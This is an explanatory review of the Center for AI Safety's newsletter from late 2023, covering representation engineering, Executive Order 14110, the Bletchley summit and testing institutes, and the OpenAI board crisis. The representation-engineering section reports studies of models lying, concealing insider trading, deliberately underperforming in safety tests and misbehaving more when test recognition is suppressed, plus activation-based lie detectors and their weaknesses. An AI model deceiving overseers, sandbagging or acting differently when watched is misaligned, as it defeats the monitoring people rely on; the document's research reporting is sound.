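# The Center for AI Safety's newsletter, October to December 2023

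## October 2023: the newsletter and its report on representation engineering

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that researches the risks of AI, supports other researchers in the field and advises governments. Its director is Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher. Since April 2023 CAIS has published the AI Safety Newsletter for readers outside the field. A regular issue opens with "No technical background required," followed by two to four short reports on recent events and a list of links. Most of the reports include some of CAIS's own judgement. The dates below are when issues of CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2023) appeared under its name on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site.

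- *AI Safety Newsletter #23*, 4 October 2023: new models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; the Hollywood writers' contract; Amazon's investment in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, and Anthropic's new policies; representation engineering.
- *AI Safety Newsletter #24*, 18 October: China's draft technical rules for generative AI, under which providers would sample their training data and show that at least 96% of it is lawful; tighter US export controls on AI chips; models for international AI institutions; the dispute over open-source AI, after researchers showed how easily further training strips out a model's safeguards.
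- *AI Safety Newsletter #25*, 31 October: President Biden's executive order on AI, the UK's AI Safety Summit and voluntary safety testing.
- *National Institutions for AI Safety* (issue 26), 15 November: new government bodies for testing AI, the summit's results, and models from OpenAI and from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.
- *AISN #27*, 7 December: Vitalik Buterin's essay on defensive technology, the OpenAI board crisis and a US Senate bill.
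- *AISN #28*, 23 December: CAIS's review of its own year.
- *AISN #29*, 4 January 2024: the EU AI Act, four weeks after negotiators agreed on it; the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI; a congressional letter on research standards in AI safety.

CAIS took part in much of what it reported. Its researchers led the work on representation engineering. It was also advising xAI and, by its own account in issue 28, served as "one of the primary technical advisors" on the science track of the UK summit. The newsletter disclosed some of these ties at the time. A note under issue 26's report on xAI's first model names Hendrycks as an adviser to the company, and issue 25 lists vacancies at Open Philanthropy and mentions that the foundation funds CAIS. The newsletter did not disclose the advisory role at the summit until its year-end review. It still reports on CAIS's own work. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott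 and Hendrycks (2026) covered a public statement against Anthropic and told readers that CAIS had led it.

At the end of 2023, CAIS counted just over 7,500 subscribers across two newsletters, the AI Safety Newsletter and a technical one. A year later, CAIS reported in *AISN #45* (2024) that the AI Safety Newsletter alone had more than 24,000 subscribers, three times as many as at the start of 2024.

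### Finding a direction for honesty

In issue 23, CAIS described its own paper in three paragraphs, without figures. It compared the method to "taking a snapshot of what the AI is thinking" and called it a possible "pivotal step" towards safer systems. The work is more specific and easier to assess than that description suggests.

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens. At every layer of the network, each token has its own long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. In 2023, most researchers trying to understand these networks looked for single neurons, or small circuits of them, and tried to work out what each one did. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues instead studied the whole list of activations and looked for patterns that go with a concept such as honesty, much as neuroscientists use brain scans to relate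 a mental task to activity across many cells.

To study honesty, the researchers first gave the model pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contained the same true statement from an existing dataset, but one told the model to be honest and the other told it to be dishonest. Differences inside the network should therefore come mostly from the instruction. For concepts that the model only has to recognise, such as truthfulness or risk, they used a simpler prompt, asking the model how much of the concept a text contains.

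They then recorded the model's activations. For honesty, they did this at every token of the response because they reasoned that the model has to carry out the instruction each time it produces a word. For recognised concepts, they recorded activations only at the last token of the prompt, immediately before the answer.

In the third step, they subtracted one set of activations from the other, pair by pair, and ran principal component analysis on the differences. This standard technique finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. For honesty, they first reversed the sign of every second difference, because the analysis normally begins by subtracting the average, and if all the differences pointed the same way, that would remove most of the signal. The first principal component is the reading vector, v. Between 5 and 128 examples were typically enough to find one.

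The score for a new piece of text is the dot product of its activations R and the vector v, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A higher score means more of whatever the vector tracks. Real activations have thousands of entries, but in an example with only two, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and R = (2, 1), the score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0.

Zou and colleagues call the method unsupervised because the direction itself comes from unlabelled examples. That is fair, except that the analysis doesn't show which end of the direction corresponds to truth. In their main test, they used a few labelled examples (25 in one version) to determine this and to pick the best layer.

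### Changing the activations

The simplest way to push the model along a direction v is to add v to the activations while the model is running. In the toy example, this changes R to (2.6, 1.8) and raises the score from 2.0 to 3.0; subtracting v instead would lower it to 1.0. Projection removes the direction altogether by computing R − (R·v / |v|²)v. In the example, this gives (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and the score becomes 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The rest of the activation pattern stays the same.

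A fixed vector's weakness is that it pushes every input the same way, so Zou and colleagues also tried contrast vectors. For each new question, they ran the model under two opposite instructions, one to answer truthfully and one to answer untruthfully, and used the difference between the two sets of activations as the push for that question. A change in an early layer alters all the later ones, so they had to recompute the difference layer by layer. This method takes more than three times the usual computation for every answer.

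Their third approach, low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA), moves that extra computation into training. The researchers attached small adjustable matrices to the model's attention weights and trained them until the activations under a neutral prompt came close to the original activations plus the contrast vector. The matrices can then be merged into the model, which runs at about its normal speed.

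### What the experiments found

The main test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite answers based on common misconceptions. In its hardest multiple-choice version, only one option is correct, and the standard procedure takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The models were the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

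| Model | Standard scoring | Model rates each answer in words | Reading vector scores each answer | Control: add reading vector | Control: contrast vector | Control: LoRRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 | 34.1 | 47.9 | 42.3 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 | 42.4 | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

For the fourth column, the researchers left the model unchanged, used the vector to score the answer options, and took the highest-scoring option as the answer. The ranges cover three different sets of examples for finding the direction. The results are close, which is decent evidence that the direction isn't an accident of one dataset.

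The most striking result is the largest model's rise from 29.9% to 69.8%. When the researchers just asked this 70B model how truthful each answer was, it scored 59.2%, so about 29 of the 40 points came from asking a better question. Access to the internals added the other 11. On the 13B model, one of the three reading vectors did slightly worse than asking. Reading the internals helped most on the 7B model, where asking gained almost nothing.

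Zou and colleagues conclude from the gap between the standard scores and the reading scores that the models largely have the right answer internally but knowingly give a different one, and so are dishonest. The data also allow a less dramatic explanation. Standard scoring favors the most probable sentence, and a popular myth is often a very probable sentence, regardless of how the model would judge the myth if asked. They also conclude that larger models have better internal models of truth. The 70B results fit that, but the 13B model scored below the 7B model with all three sets of examples.

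The control results don't have the first of these problems, because the scoring stays the same and only the activations change. The 13B model scored 35.9% without intervention, 54.0% with the contrast vector, and 47.5% with LoRRA. Adding the plain reading vector raised that model's score by 6.5 points and the smaller model's by 3.1. This is the operation in the toy example and the one closest to what readers of issue 23 would have pictured.

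A second experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures that tracks how much power an agent acquires and how many immoral things it does. CAIS lists the benchmark among its own research for the year, so it was testing its own method on its own benchmark. The researchers used LoRRA to reduce power-seeking and immorality and averaged the results over 30 games. The 7B model's power score fell from 106.2 to 100.0 and its immorality score from 100.2 to 93.5, while its reward in the games hardly changed, from 19.5 to 19.4. The 13B model showed drops of similar size. Using LoRRA to increase these behaviours made the 7B model clearly more immoral but barely affected the 13B model, whose power score went from 105.4 to 105.5. These effects are modest, around 6% for power, and the averages come without error margins. Issue 23 overstated them by describing the work as guiding AI agents "to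 avoid immoral or power-seeking behaviors".

The researchers also built a lie detector by adding the honesty scores over the middle 20 layers and reversing the sign. The underlying vector distinguished held-out examples of honest and dishonest instructions more than 90% of the time. For the more important case, in which nobody has told the model to lie, the evidence consists of worked examples. In one, the model plays a student who has secretly thrown out the teacher's gradebook and has to report a grade. When the researchers added an incentive to cheat, the model claimed a B+ and the detector responded strongly. The detector also responded to phrases in which the model was only discussing the consequences of lying.

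That is a problem for a lie detector, and a similar detector for immorality had the same problem. It reacted to the words "use the gun" in a harmless output. Zou and colleagues concede that this may mean "the indicator does not reliably track intent, if one exists", and they leave a full evaluation of lie detection to later research. The newsletter did not include this caveat.

Another experiment helps explain why a direction can accurately read a concept without controlling the model's output. The researchers compared several ways of computing the direction for utility, meaning how good or bad a situation is for someone. Logistic regression, a standard supervised method, gave the most accurate readings, but pushing the model along that direction changed its output little or not at all. The direction correlated with utility, but the network apparently didn't use it. Taking the difference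 between the average activations of the two groups worked best overall.

### Was it the first?

In issue 28, CAIS described the work as "the first paper" to make models lie or tell the truth by intervening on their internals. This seems inconsistent with the paper's account of earlier research. Zou and colleagues cite Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 study by Li and others that edited activations to make a model's answers more truthful. They also cite ActAdd, a method by Turner and others that steers a model by adding the difference between the activations of two prompts, and they use a variant of it as a baseline in their experiments. They present their methods as improvements on this line of work and do not claim to be the first to make models lie or tell the truth this way.

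The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had also described the Li study's method in the tenth issue of its technical newsletter. The method finds the parts of the network that best predict truthfulness and shifts their activations in the truthful direction while the model answers. CAIS noted as a drawback that the more truthful models refused more questions.

A narrower version of the claim might hold up. Zou and colleagues distinguish truthfulness (agreement with the facts) from honesty (agreement with what the model itself represents as true). They also pushed models both toward and away from honesty, and got an honest model to state that the world's highest mountain is in the United States. But their numerical evidence for control of honesty is the score on TruthfulQA, the same benchmark that Li and others used, so the distinction does little to separate the two papers, and "one of the first"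 would have been accurate.

Issue 23 repeated the claim of a record on TruthfulQA, and a reader questioned it at once on the forum LessWrong, where the issue appeared as *OpenAI releases GPT-4 with Vision and DALL·E-3, announces Red Teaming Network*. The reader asked where the figure of 18% came from and why there was no comparison with Inference-Time Intervention. Another user passed on an answer from Andy Zou, the paper's first author. The 18 points are the gain over the model's own baseline (54.0 minus 35.9). Zou gave a reasonable defence for leaving out Inference-Time Intervention. It trains on TruthfulQA questions, which breaks the rule that a model should not see any of them before the test, and his team had tried a version of it anyway and found it weaker. Zou also put GPT-4 at about 60% on the same test, above the steered model's 54%, so the record was only for steering methods on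 a small model.

### Later tests of steering and lie detection

The main theoretical worry is about the assumption that a concept corresponds to a straight line through the space of activations. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence and found good support for the weak claim that some concepts work this way, but much less for the claim that all of them do. Networks also seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions overlap. Changing activations along one direction may therefore affect other concepts, and several changes at once may reinforce or cancel each other. Bartoszcze and colleagues list loss of general performance among the method's risks and doubt that one procedure can work for every concept. These reservations carry some extra weight because the survey is favorable to the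 approach overall and its first author works at a company, Wisent AI.

Steering by editing activations has done poorly in direct comparisons. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of methods on two of Google's small open models and found that ordinary prompting steered them better than any technique that edits activations. For detection, simple directions computed from average activations performed best.

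Lie detection has worked better, though only to a point. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, partly using the honest and dishonest instructions from the 2023 paper. They then tested the detectors on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed in a safety test. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary chats, the detectors caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still considered this too weak to rely on as a defence. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025), a collection of some 73,000 lies and honest answers from four open models, supports this caution. Existing detectors consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could spot from the transcript alone,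 for which one would most want to look inside the model.

Developers have nonetheless found uses for both halves of the method. CAIS followed up with circuit breakers, which train a model to divert its activations when it begins to produce something harmful. It reported in *AISN #45* that contestants needed twenty thousand attempts to get past them. Google monitors its public Gemini models with detectors that read activations, though these look for misuse, such as help with cyberattacks, rather than lying. *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier designs did badly on long inputs and had to be rebuilt. Anthropic used steering to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it in September 2025. Its researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, and in some of those runs the model misbehaved more often.

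## 30 October to 15 November 2023: Executive Order 14110 and the Bletchley Park summit

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park two days later. CAIS covered the order in issue 25 and the results of the summit in issue 26. Both governments wanted to know more about the most powerful models than companies were then obliged to tell them. Biden's order legally required companies to report to the government, but that requirement is no longer in force. The British government relied on voluntary promises, which companies have only partly kept.

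### What the order required

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can bind companies only through powers Congress has granted, and any later president can cancel it. Biden based the main requirement of Executive Order 14110 on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct industry for national defence and demand information from companies.

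The duty applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models". The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in a wide range of contexts. They must also be good at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do such tasks well. The order gives three examples of these tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and escaping human control through deception. A model with built-in safeguards still meets the definition, which is sensible because further training can easily remove them.

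Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to make these developers report on three matters:

- training runs under way or planned, and how the company protects them against sophisticated attackers;
- who holds the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and how the company secures them;
- the results of red-teaming, meaning tests that try to make the model fail or cause harm, and what the company did about them.

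Owners of large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how much computing power they had.

The White House added thresholds that a company can check before training a model, presumably because nobody can be sure in advance what the model will be capable of. These applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The main threshold was 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A computing cluster was covered if it had a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second and its machines were in one data centre, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

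At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that size would perform 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Training runs usually get well under half the theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. In 2023 such a cluster would have needed around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The research group Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the main threshold, and no model known at the time exceeded it. (The EU chose a threshold ten times lower.)

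Biden also used emergency powers meant to counter foreign cyberattacks to regulate cloud computing. The Commerce Department was to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used for malicious hacking. Foreign companies reselling American cloud services would have to check their foreign customers' identities.

The other measure concerned synthetic DNA, which laboratories buy from specialised suppliers and a malicious customer could use to build a pathogen. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework for screening DNA orders. Agencies that fund life-sciences research then had another 180 days to make their grants conditional on buying from suppliers that followed it. Suppliers had no legal duty to screen orders, but they stood to lose many customers if they didn't.

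### How issue 25 described the order

In issue 25, the Center for AI Safety concluded that the order gave the White House "visibility" into AI development but did not require companies to adopt sufficient or effective safety practices. Section 4.2 supports this conclusion. Until the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had written guidance on red-teaming, a developer had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a few listed dangers, including biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no results to report, and a bad result did not prevent a company from releasing the model.

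CAIS was less careful with the details. It said the White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies in June 2023, but the White House announced them on 21 July. It also said the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme for sharing computing power and data, was for researchers "outside of academia". Under the order, the resource is intended for "the research community", and its planners had mainly university researchers in mind. CAIS may have meant researchers outside industry.

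Other mistakes made the order sound stricter than it was. CAIS wrote that foreign cloud customers would have to verify their identity to the US government. They would have shown their documents to the company selling the service, and the government would have received reports only on customers training large and potentially dangerous models. CAIS also quoted the order as requiring developers to share the results of "all red-team safety tests", but that phrase comes from the White House's press summary, and section 4.2 of the order is narrower. CAIS mentioned a report specifically on the biological risks of open-source AI, but section 4.6 requires one on the risks and benefits of openly available models in general.

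### The order's fifteen months

Commerce began by using the interim thresholds. In January 2024 the White House announced that the department had used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful systems to submit reports, including on their safety tests. That September, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never took effect. The department also proposed the identity checks for cloud customers in January 2024, but did not adopt them before Biden left office.

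Donald Trump had promised to cancel the order, and CAIS linked to that promise in issue 27, five weeks after Biden signed it. Trump cancelled it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) pointed out that he left in place a later Biden order on energy and data centres, which fitted his wish for the industry to grow.

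Some of the work done under the order outlasted it. NIST had already published its guidance on generative AI, and the Commerce Department had published a report recommending that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for the time being. The White House had issued the DNA screening framework in April 2024, and Trump told officials to revise or replace it in May 2025. The reporting duty, which CAIS had singled out as useful, depended entirely on the order and ended with it.

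### The declaration and the expert panel

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, published on the first day of the summit. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), they recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They agreed to identify shared risks and build policies "across our countries" to address them, while accepting that approaches may differ with national circumstances and law. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

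In issue 26, the Center for AI Safety reported this accurately and made the fair point that the declaration "doesn't set concrete policy goals". The declaration's value was mainly diplomatic, because Chinese and American officials had endorsed the same description of the danger.

Before the summit, Sunak had proposed an expert panel, which CAIS compared to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that summarises climate science for governments. According to the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), the countries agreed that Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, would lead a "State of the Science" report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI.

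This promise has held up best. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, in time for the next summit, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The second, published in February 2026, divides the risks into misuse, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic effects such as mass job losses. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) adopts these three categories to explain to Congress what there is to regulate.

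CAIS told readers that the next summit would be in South Korea in six months. Britain announced only that Korea would co-host a "mini virtual summit" and that France would hold the next in-person meeting a year later. In May 2024, ministers met in Seoul and national leaders met by video, which was closer to CAIS's description than to Britain's.

The later meetings moved away from Bletchley's focus on AI safety. France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration. India hosted an AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

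### New institutes for testing models

CAIS opened issue 26 with the Collingridge dilemma. Governments need time to learn about a technology before they regulate it, but by then it may have spread too far to control. CAIS saw the new testing bodies in Britain, the United States and Singapore as a simple way for governments to learn sooner.

The British body was the furthest along. It began as the Foundation Model Taskforce and became the Frontier AI Taskforce before Sunak announced it as the AI Safety Institute. It would examine misuse, effects on society, the security of AI systems and loss of control. In issue 25, CAIS had speculated that it might become a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory that many countries share. But according to issue 26, the institute belonged to the British government and would neither regulate nor make policy.

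The American institute was to be part of NIST and develop standards and tests. CAIS noted that Congress had given it no money and that NIST had only about 20 people working on emerging technologies and responsible AI. Singapore had set up a Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, where companies, academics and nonprofits could test models together, including for extreme risks such as autonomous replication and deception. CAIS counted this testing programme among the national institutions, although Singapore did not name an AI safety institute until May 2024.

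Neither of the larger institutes still has "safety" in its name. Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute in February 2025, saying it would focus on crime and national security and not deal with bias or free speech. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Frazier's article on the revocation had listed the infrastructure for testing advanced models among the things Trump reversed, but the institute survived with a different brief.

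### Who promised what on testing

CAIS reported in issue 26 that "eight leading AI labs", including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had agreed to give several governments early access to their models. The summit's record differs on the number of labs and, more importantly, on what they agreed to.

*Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), the chair's statement from the session on 2 November, lists ten names, or nine companies if Google DeepMind is counted as part of Google: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Ten countries and the European Union took part. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration the day before but did not take part in the session.

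They agreed that governments and developers should work together on testing new models for risks to security, safety and society. Governments would ensure that outsiders evaluated models developed in their own countries, before and after release, and would share the results where they safely could. No company undertook in the statement to hand over a model, which left little basis for holding a company to its pledge later. Sunak went further in the press release, announcing an agreement to test models "before and after they are released", and CAIS's account is closer to his description than to the statement.

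Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not let the British institute test their models before release. That August, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before those models came out in late 2024. At least two companies therefore gave the pre-release access that readers of issue 26 would have expected from all eight. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that the American agreements did not cover every leading developer or require anyone to publish the test results.

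### Early access and export controls in 2026

The US government returned to the question because of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which invites developers to give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners".

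The new order works differently from Biden's in almost every respect. Biden's order used a published threshold, based on the amount of computation used in training, to determine which models it covered. Trump told the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Reporting was compulsory under Biden's order, but Trump's scheme is voluntary, and under section 3(c) it cannot be read as authorizing compulsory licensing or approval. NIST, the parent body of the American institute, has only a consulting role. The Congressional Research Service sees a continuing shift from AI safety to protection against threats such as cyberattacks, and warns of gaps if important developers decline to take part.

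Testing what a model can do has some advantage over counting the operations used to train it. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, presents the classified benchmark as a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's order, because it could show when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The drawback is that outsiders can't see where that threshold is.

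On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed, the Commerce Department departed from the voluntary approach by barring Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone.

*Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*, an issue of Transformer's weekly AI policy briefing, describes events that are awkward for anyone who had put their hopes in early access. Commerce and CAISI had reportedly tested Fable before its release, and nobody told Anthropic to hold it back. Amazon researchers soon got the model to reveal software flaws, and Amazon's chief executive mentioned this to officials. Anthropic argued that the finding was minor, and an independent expert agreed. The government reportedly gave the company 90 minutes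 to withdraw both models, then turned to export controls. When Anthropic's chief executive objected that the models could not stay available under such an order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is said to have answered, "That's the point." A week later it was still unclear how serious the flaw was, or how much the administration's existing quarrels with Anthropic had contributed.

The shutdown lasted nineteen days, by Tech Policy Press's count. Its legal basis remains doubtful. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) appeared. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, export law is a strained fit. Commerce could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered model weights was part of a Biden-era rule that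 Trump's officials had rescinded in May 2025.

OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners, and said the government had asked it to. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a general release. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though it grants that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The conservative-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also describes a de facto licensing regime. Two cases in a month are limited evidence of a system, but one company lost its product for nearly three weeks and another waited for permission, neither of which happened under Biden's order.

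The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either criterion. During the 30-day review, developers would have to limit their own employees' access and keep detailed logs. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which gives the government a realistic version to test but little time to ask for changes.

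The text was still secret when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) on 10 September. A month later, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed questions that outsiders still could not answer, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, the British institute could lose the early access to American models that issue 26 had told readers to expect.

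## 17 November to 7 December 2023: the OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. He had his job back within five days. OpenAI's structure was supposed to let its directors stop the company if necessary. CAIS reviewed the crisis in issue 27.

### The nonprofit and the profit cap

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and set up a for-profit company in 2019 to raise money for training large models. The nonprofit's board kept control of the company through its power to choose and remove the chief executive. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity.

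OpenAI also capped investors' profits. The Center for AI Safety explained in issue 23 that the first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. In issue 27, the center reported a recent rule change that would raise the cap by 20% a year from 2025.

Because that increase compounds, the cap after n years is 100 × 1.2ⁿ times the investment, or about 207 times after four years and 619 times after ten. After ten years, an investor who put in $10 million could have kept $6.2 billion instead of $1 billion. Even an investment that reached the cap in 2025 would have had to keep growing by more than 20% a year before the nonprofit got anything from it. CAIS reported the change in one sentence and did not calculate how much it weakened the cap.

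### Five days in November

Three of the board's six members worked for OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (its president and the board's chair) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders removed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman resigned that evening. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, had no part in the decision.

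The Center for AI Safety described an earlier quarrel between Altman and Toner. Toner had co-written a paper that partly blamed the release of ChatGPT for speeding up AI development and praised Anthropic for holding back its model Claude. Altman confronted her about it and, according to later press reports, then tried to play other directors against each other to get her off the board.

Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The talks failed on Sunday night, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research team there, and it offered jobs to their colleagues. On Monday, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed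 too and wrote, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse would be "consistent with the mission".

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury Secretary, joined him. Microsoft would get a non-voting seat, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation.

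The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they couldn't keep him out once the staff were ready to leave together and Microsoft was ready to hire them. The letter is weaker evidence of how much the staff trusted Altman, because many of them were about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk.

### What came out later

The clearest mistake in issue 27 is the statement that Murati and Brockman both resigned within days. Only Brockman did. Murati lost the interim post to Shear, signed the staff letter and went back to being chief technology officer until she left in September 2024.

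Nobody outside OpenAI could have known in 2023 how much Murati had contributed to the firing. In October 2025, Sutskever testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati.

Issue 27 did better on the dispute over Toner's paper. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said Altman had lied to other directors to push her out. She also gave the examples missing from the board's announcement, saying that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter, that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever confirmed the substance of her "consistent with the mission" remark and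 thought she had put it even more directly. CAIS also sensibly left out the rumour that a secret research breakthrough had frightened the board.

The law firm WilmerHale finished the internal investigation in March 2024, after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm blamed a breakdown of trust, found that the directors had acted within their authority, and concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances had not caused the decision to remove him. This finding bears on issue 27, which described only one specific quarrel, over a paper on the pace of development. OpenAI never published the full report, and the firm worked for directors who owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back.

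Musk's case went to trial in April 2026, and most of the participants testified under oath. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who had given it $38 million, argued that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable purpose. Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for around a year before the firing. Sutskever put his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, so he had no financial reason to make the company look bad.

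McCauley's testimony helps reconcile the board's reasons with the law firm's findings. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that she described a "toxic culture" in which others were copying Altman's dishonesty, and growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the company as the stakes for safety rose. On this account, the directors thought they would need reliable information later and did not expect to get it from Altman, though no particular product had alarmed them.

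Altman answered that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticised how the directors had handled his removal. His supporters have a strong case on this point, because the board gave staff and investors a serious accusation without supporting evidence and had no workable plan for what followed. McCauley heard that Altman and Brockman were meanwhile phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." In a text exchange reported by Fortune (2026), Altman asked Murati whether matters were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad."

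OpenAI also used testimony from some of the same witnesses. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that OpenAI closed its case with recorded testimony from McCauley and Murati to show that its leaders had believed they needed enormous outside investment.

The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73* reported that on 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Musk called the decision a technicality and said he would appeal. Because the verdict was about when he sued, it did not settle whether Altman had misled the board or whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

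### How OpenAI is governed now

The verdict also left OpenAI's new structure in place. In October 2025 the for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns, so the 20% rule no longer matters. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's share.

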